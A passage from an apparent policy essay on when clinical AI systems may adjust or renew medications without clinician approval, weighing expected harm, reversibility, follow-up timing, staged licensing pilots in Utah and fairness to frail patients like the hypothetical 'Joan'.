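An emergency is a harder test for all four rules. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and gives a shock without anyone pressing a button. The software is usually conventional rather than AI, but the decision has the same structure. The patient could hardly be more vulnerable, and nobody can undo a shock. But without a shock or CPR, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest that a shock can treat falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute.

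Suppose a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, and the device makes a fatal error 2% of the time. A clinician who caught half of those errors would prevent an average of 10 units of harm per shock. But if approval took three minutes, about one patient in five would die because of the delay, an average of 200 units of harm per shock.

| Rule | Joan's routine dose | Tom's surgery | Cardiac arrest |
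|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion wins | Approval | Approval | Approval, which costs lives |
| No irreversible action without approval | AI acts alone | Approval | Approval, which costs lives |
| Weigh the two | Approval if its burden is below 1.6 | Approval if its burden is below 1.0 | Device acts |
| Add safeguards, same autonomy | AI acts, and someone calls the next day | Depends on the rule for the action | Depends on the rule for the action |

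Weighing gives the best answers in this table, but partly because the table's measure is expected harm, which is what weighing minimises. A strict rule may do better in practice when the estimates are poor. Its worst failures are in emergencies, and hospitals can write exceptions for those in advance, as they already do for defibrillators. An exception for Joan's diuretic is harder to write because the dose change is routine on most days and urgent on a few.

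### Making an action easier to undo

A clinic may be able to avoid the conflict by changing the action. Joan's expected harm is about 3.2 units each time the AI acts alone. If the AI changed her dose in smaller steps, so that an uncorrected error did 100 units of harm instead of 200, expected harm would fall by 1.6 units, which is as much as prior approval prevents.

The insulin pump trials support making small changes, but a pump can measure the result of each one within minutes. A blood-pressure tablet may take days to reach its full effect, so an AI that adjusted the dose slightly every day would be acting before it knew what the last change had done.

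A clinician could also approve a series of small steps in advance instead of approving each one. In a 2014 trial in *JAMA*, McManus and colleagues tested a version of this without AI. They randomly assigned 552 British patients at high risk of heart disease or stroke either to usual care or to measuring their own blood pressure and increasing their medicines under a plan agreed with their doctor. After a year, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) was 9.2 points lower in the self-managing group, and adverse events were similar. The result makes pre-approved plans promising for AI, but these patients could monitor themselves, so it is weak evidence about people with dementia.

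Short supplies limit how long an error can last. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI may renew medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for stable adults. If each renewal includes a real check, 30-day supplies give three times as many chances to spot a problem as 90-day supplies, but they also give a forgetful patient three times as many chances to run out. In a 2018 review in the *British Journal of General Practice*, King and colleagues found that patients with longer prescriptions tended to take their medicines more reliably. Utah has not published a comparison of supply lengths.

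The timing of follow-up matters as much as whether it happens. In *Risk of adverse events following the initiation of antihypertensives in older people*, Jödicke, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied UK patients over 65 who were frail, took many medicines or had recently had an emergency admission. They compared each person's risk at different times, which avoids confusing the drug's effect with stable differences between people. Falls were 35 to 50% more frequent in the first 30 days of treatment, with no increase afterwards.

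The risk of acute kidney injury was four to seven times higher in the first 30 days, although that estimate is based on few cases. Jödicke and colleagues also cite a US study in which the odds of a serious fall injury were 13% higher during the 15 days after a dose change. A clinic could therefore phone Joan within a few days and arrange a kidney test within a few weeks. A monthly spot check of the AI's prescriptions would often come after the most dangerous period. These studies support early follow-up, but none tested whether a call or a kidney test prevents the injuries.

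### Making errors easier to notice

For Joan, any safeguard that raises the chance of timely correction from 60% to more than about 80% prevents more harm than a clinician's approval does. A carer who visits daily might achieve that, or a blood-pressure monitor that sends its readings to a nurse. But a device helps only if the patient uses it. Many people in Fleming and Brayne's study had alarms, but in most of the falls that left someone on the floor for a long time, nobody used one. Some people thought the alarm was irrelevant to them or feared losing their independence, and others had practical difficulties with it.

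An automatic fall detector avoids one of these problems because the person does not have to press anything. Older people and carers interviewed for *It Is Always on Your Mind* saw this as a clear advantage. One recalled that her sister had been so shocked by a fall outdoors on a frosty night that she forgot to use her alarm. The interviews help explain why people might accept a detector, but they do not measure how many injuries it prevents.

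The evidence on whether alarms bring help sooner is also limited. *Fall incidents unraveled* examined film of 26 falls by three frail people. They spent an average of 11 minutes on the floor when they used an alarm and 28 minutes when they were alone and did not use one. With so few falls, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A fall detector should be able to call for help without approval, even though its user is very vulnerable. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call or visit, while waiting for someone to approve a true alarm would delay help. A clinic could likewise let an AI system summon a nurse for Joan on its own but require approval before it raised her dose. Her vulnerability would then justify giving the system more autonomy to call for help and less to change her dose.

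Other people can notice errors if they know where to look. Holland & Knight reports that prescriptions from Nolla's acne AI are marked in the record as AI-initiated, and that patients can message a physician through the app at any time. A pharmacist who sees the mark may look more closely, although she may stop after seeing many correct prescriptions. Utah has introduced both measures but has not published any test of whether they catch errors.

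### Escalating by individual features

The case of Ruth, the retired pharmacist, showed why a clinic might decide when to escalate based on a patient's individual features instead of age. For a change in blood-pressure dose, those features could include a recent fall, rapid weight loss or an overdue kidney test. The AI could also escalate when a patient who normally sends readings every day stops, since this may be the only sign that she is ill.

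Utah already uses individual triggers in Legion's pilot, and August AI's system also screens for suicidality. Participants in PHTI's workshop discussed going further by adjusting safety thresholds to each patient's risk and giving high-risk populations extra protection. That idea is still a proposal, and no results from the pilots show whether individual triggers catch more dangerous cases than group rules.

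Knowing which group a patient belongs to can also be informative. In Sheppard and colleagues' figures, the extra risk of a serious fall differed about 19-fold between people in their forties and people in their eighties, and about eightfold between fit and severely frail people. From age alone, a clinic could learn something important about the likely harm, but much less about whether anyone would notice an error. It would do better to judge that by asking who lives with the patient.

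### Earning autonomy in stages

Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested that AI systems could earn independence as trainee doctors do. *AI-PACE*, a framework for medical education, describes a similar proposal by Gin and colleagues to assess AI tools under the scheme that medical schools use for trainees.

In April 2026, the economist Alon Bergman and two colleagues proposed a formal licensing process for clinical AI systems in *JAMA*. As Bergman described it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on the US medical licensing exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under review at the clinic planning to use it. After that, it would receive a licence for limited tasks, such as taking histories and recommending next steps without prescribing, and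 would have to renew the licence every year or two.

Utah already uses stages, while Bergman's scheme is still a proposal. But Doctronic's early results cover only the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they came from the company's own physicians and that the state has begun an independent review. For the acne pilot, HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. This should make the agreement figures more trustworthy.

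Relaxing oversight in stages can reduce it for vulnerable patients before anyone knows how well the AI treats them. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* notes that competence depends on context, so a student whom teachers trust to take a history in one situation may need close supervision in another. Suppose 5% of a pilot's first 250 patients are frail and live alone, and the AI makes errors with 4% of them. Physicians would review only 12 or 13 such cases, with about a 60% chance of seeing no errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, they would need to review about 74 such cases.

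The clinic could count stages separately for each kind of patient, much as Utah now counts them for each class of drug. The AI might then act alone with healthy adults while clinicians still approved its decisions for people like Joan. But if people like her make up 5% of patients, the clinic would need nearly 1,500 patients to reach 74 such cases. To extend autonomy fairly, a pilot would have to recruit frail patients deliberately, under close review.

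Software also differs from a trainee because an update can change its behavior overnight. PHTI's workshop discussed validating a principle, such as safe dose adjustment, instead of each version, so that developers could update a model without a full resubmission. Monitoring would have to catch any version that no longer met the principle. This approach would speed up improvements, but a new version would keep autonomy that was based on an older version's record. Briefly requiring prior approval again after each major update would be safer, at least for patients for whom errors are hardest to correct.

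Liability could also shift in stages, as in a separate licensing proposal that Penn LDI describes. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while a system's licence was restricted or its task was high-risk, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy in lower-risk tasks. A developer that had to pay for its system's errors would have less reason to underestimate them.

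### Is it fair to treat groups differently?

If the AI adjusts doses without approval for both Joan and the healthy man, her expected harm is about 3.2 units per change and his is about 0.12. This uniform rule therefore exposes her to about 27 times as much expected harm, even though it looks fair because it treats them alike. Requiring approval for everyone would protect her, but most of the clinicians' time would go to people who gain little from it.

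Suppose a clinic has 100 patients like Joan and 900 like the healthy man, and approval costs 0.2 units each time. One round of dose changes would have these results:

| Who needs approval | Harm prevented | Burden of approval | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 215 | 200 | 15 |
| Only patients like Joan | 161 | 20 | 141 |

Treating the groups differently does more than nine times as much good as requiring approval for everyone. If long waits raised the harm from requiring approval to 3 units for patients like Joan, the same policy would do a net 139 units of harm, all of it to the vulnerable patients it was meant to protect. A clinic that adopts a separate rule for a group therefore has to track both how long that group waits and how many errors the rule prevents.

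Apart from the expected harm, Joan may find it insulting that a younger neighbour gets his new dose the same evening while she waits for permission. US law also restricts age and disability discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, though it allows some distinctions made for a good reason. A clinic can justify the difference better by citing a fact about Joan's safety, such as her two falls this year, than by citing only her age.

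A clinic could reduce the unfairness by offering everyone the same choice. One participant in PHTI's workshop observed that some patients want to speak to their clinician before a change in medication, while others trust the healthcare system less and may prefer to deal directly with AI. It is easy to justify letting patients ask for a clinician's approval, but harder to justify letting them waive it, because a patient who cannot recognise a wrong dose may also underestimate how much she needs the check. A clinic could let Joan waive approval if she accepted a daily call instead, which would respect her preference and still give someone a chance to notice that she had fallen.
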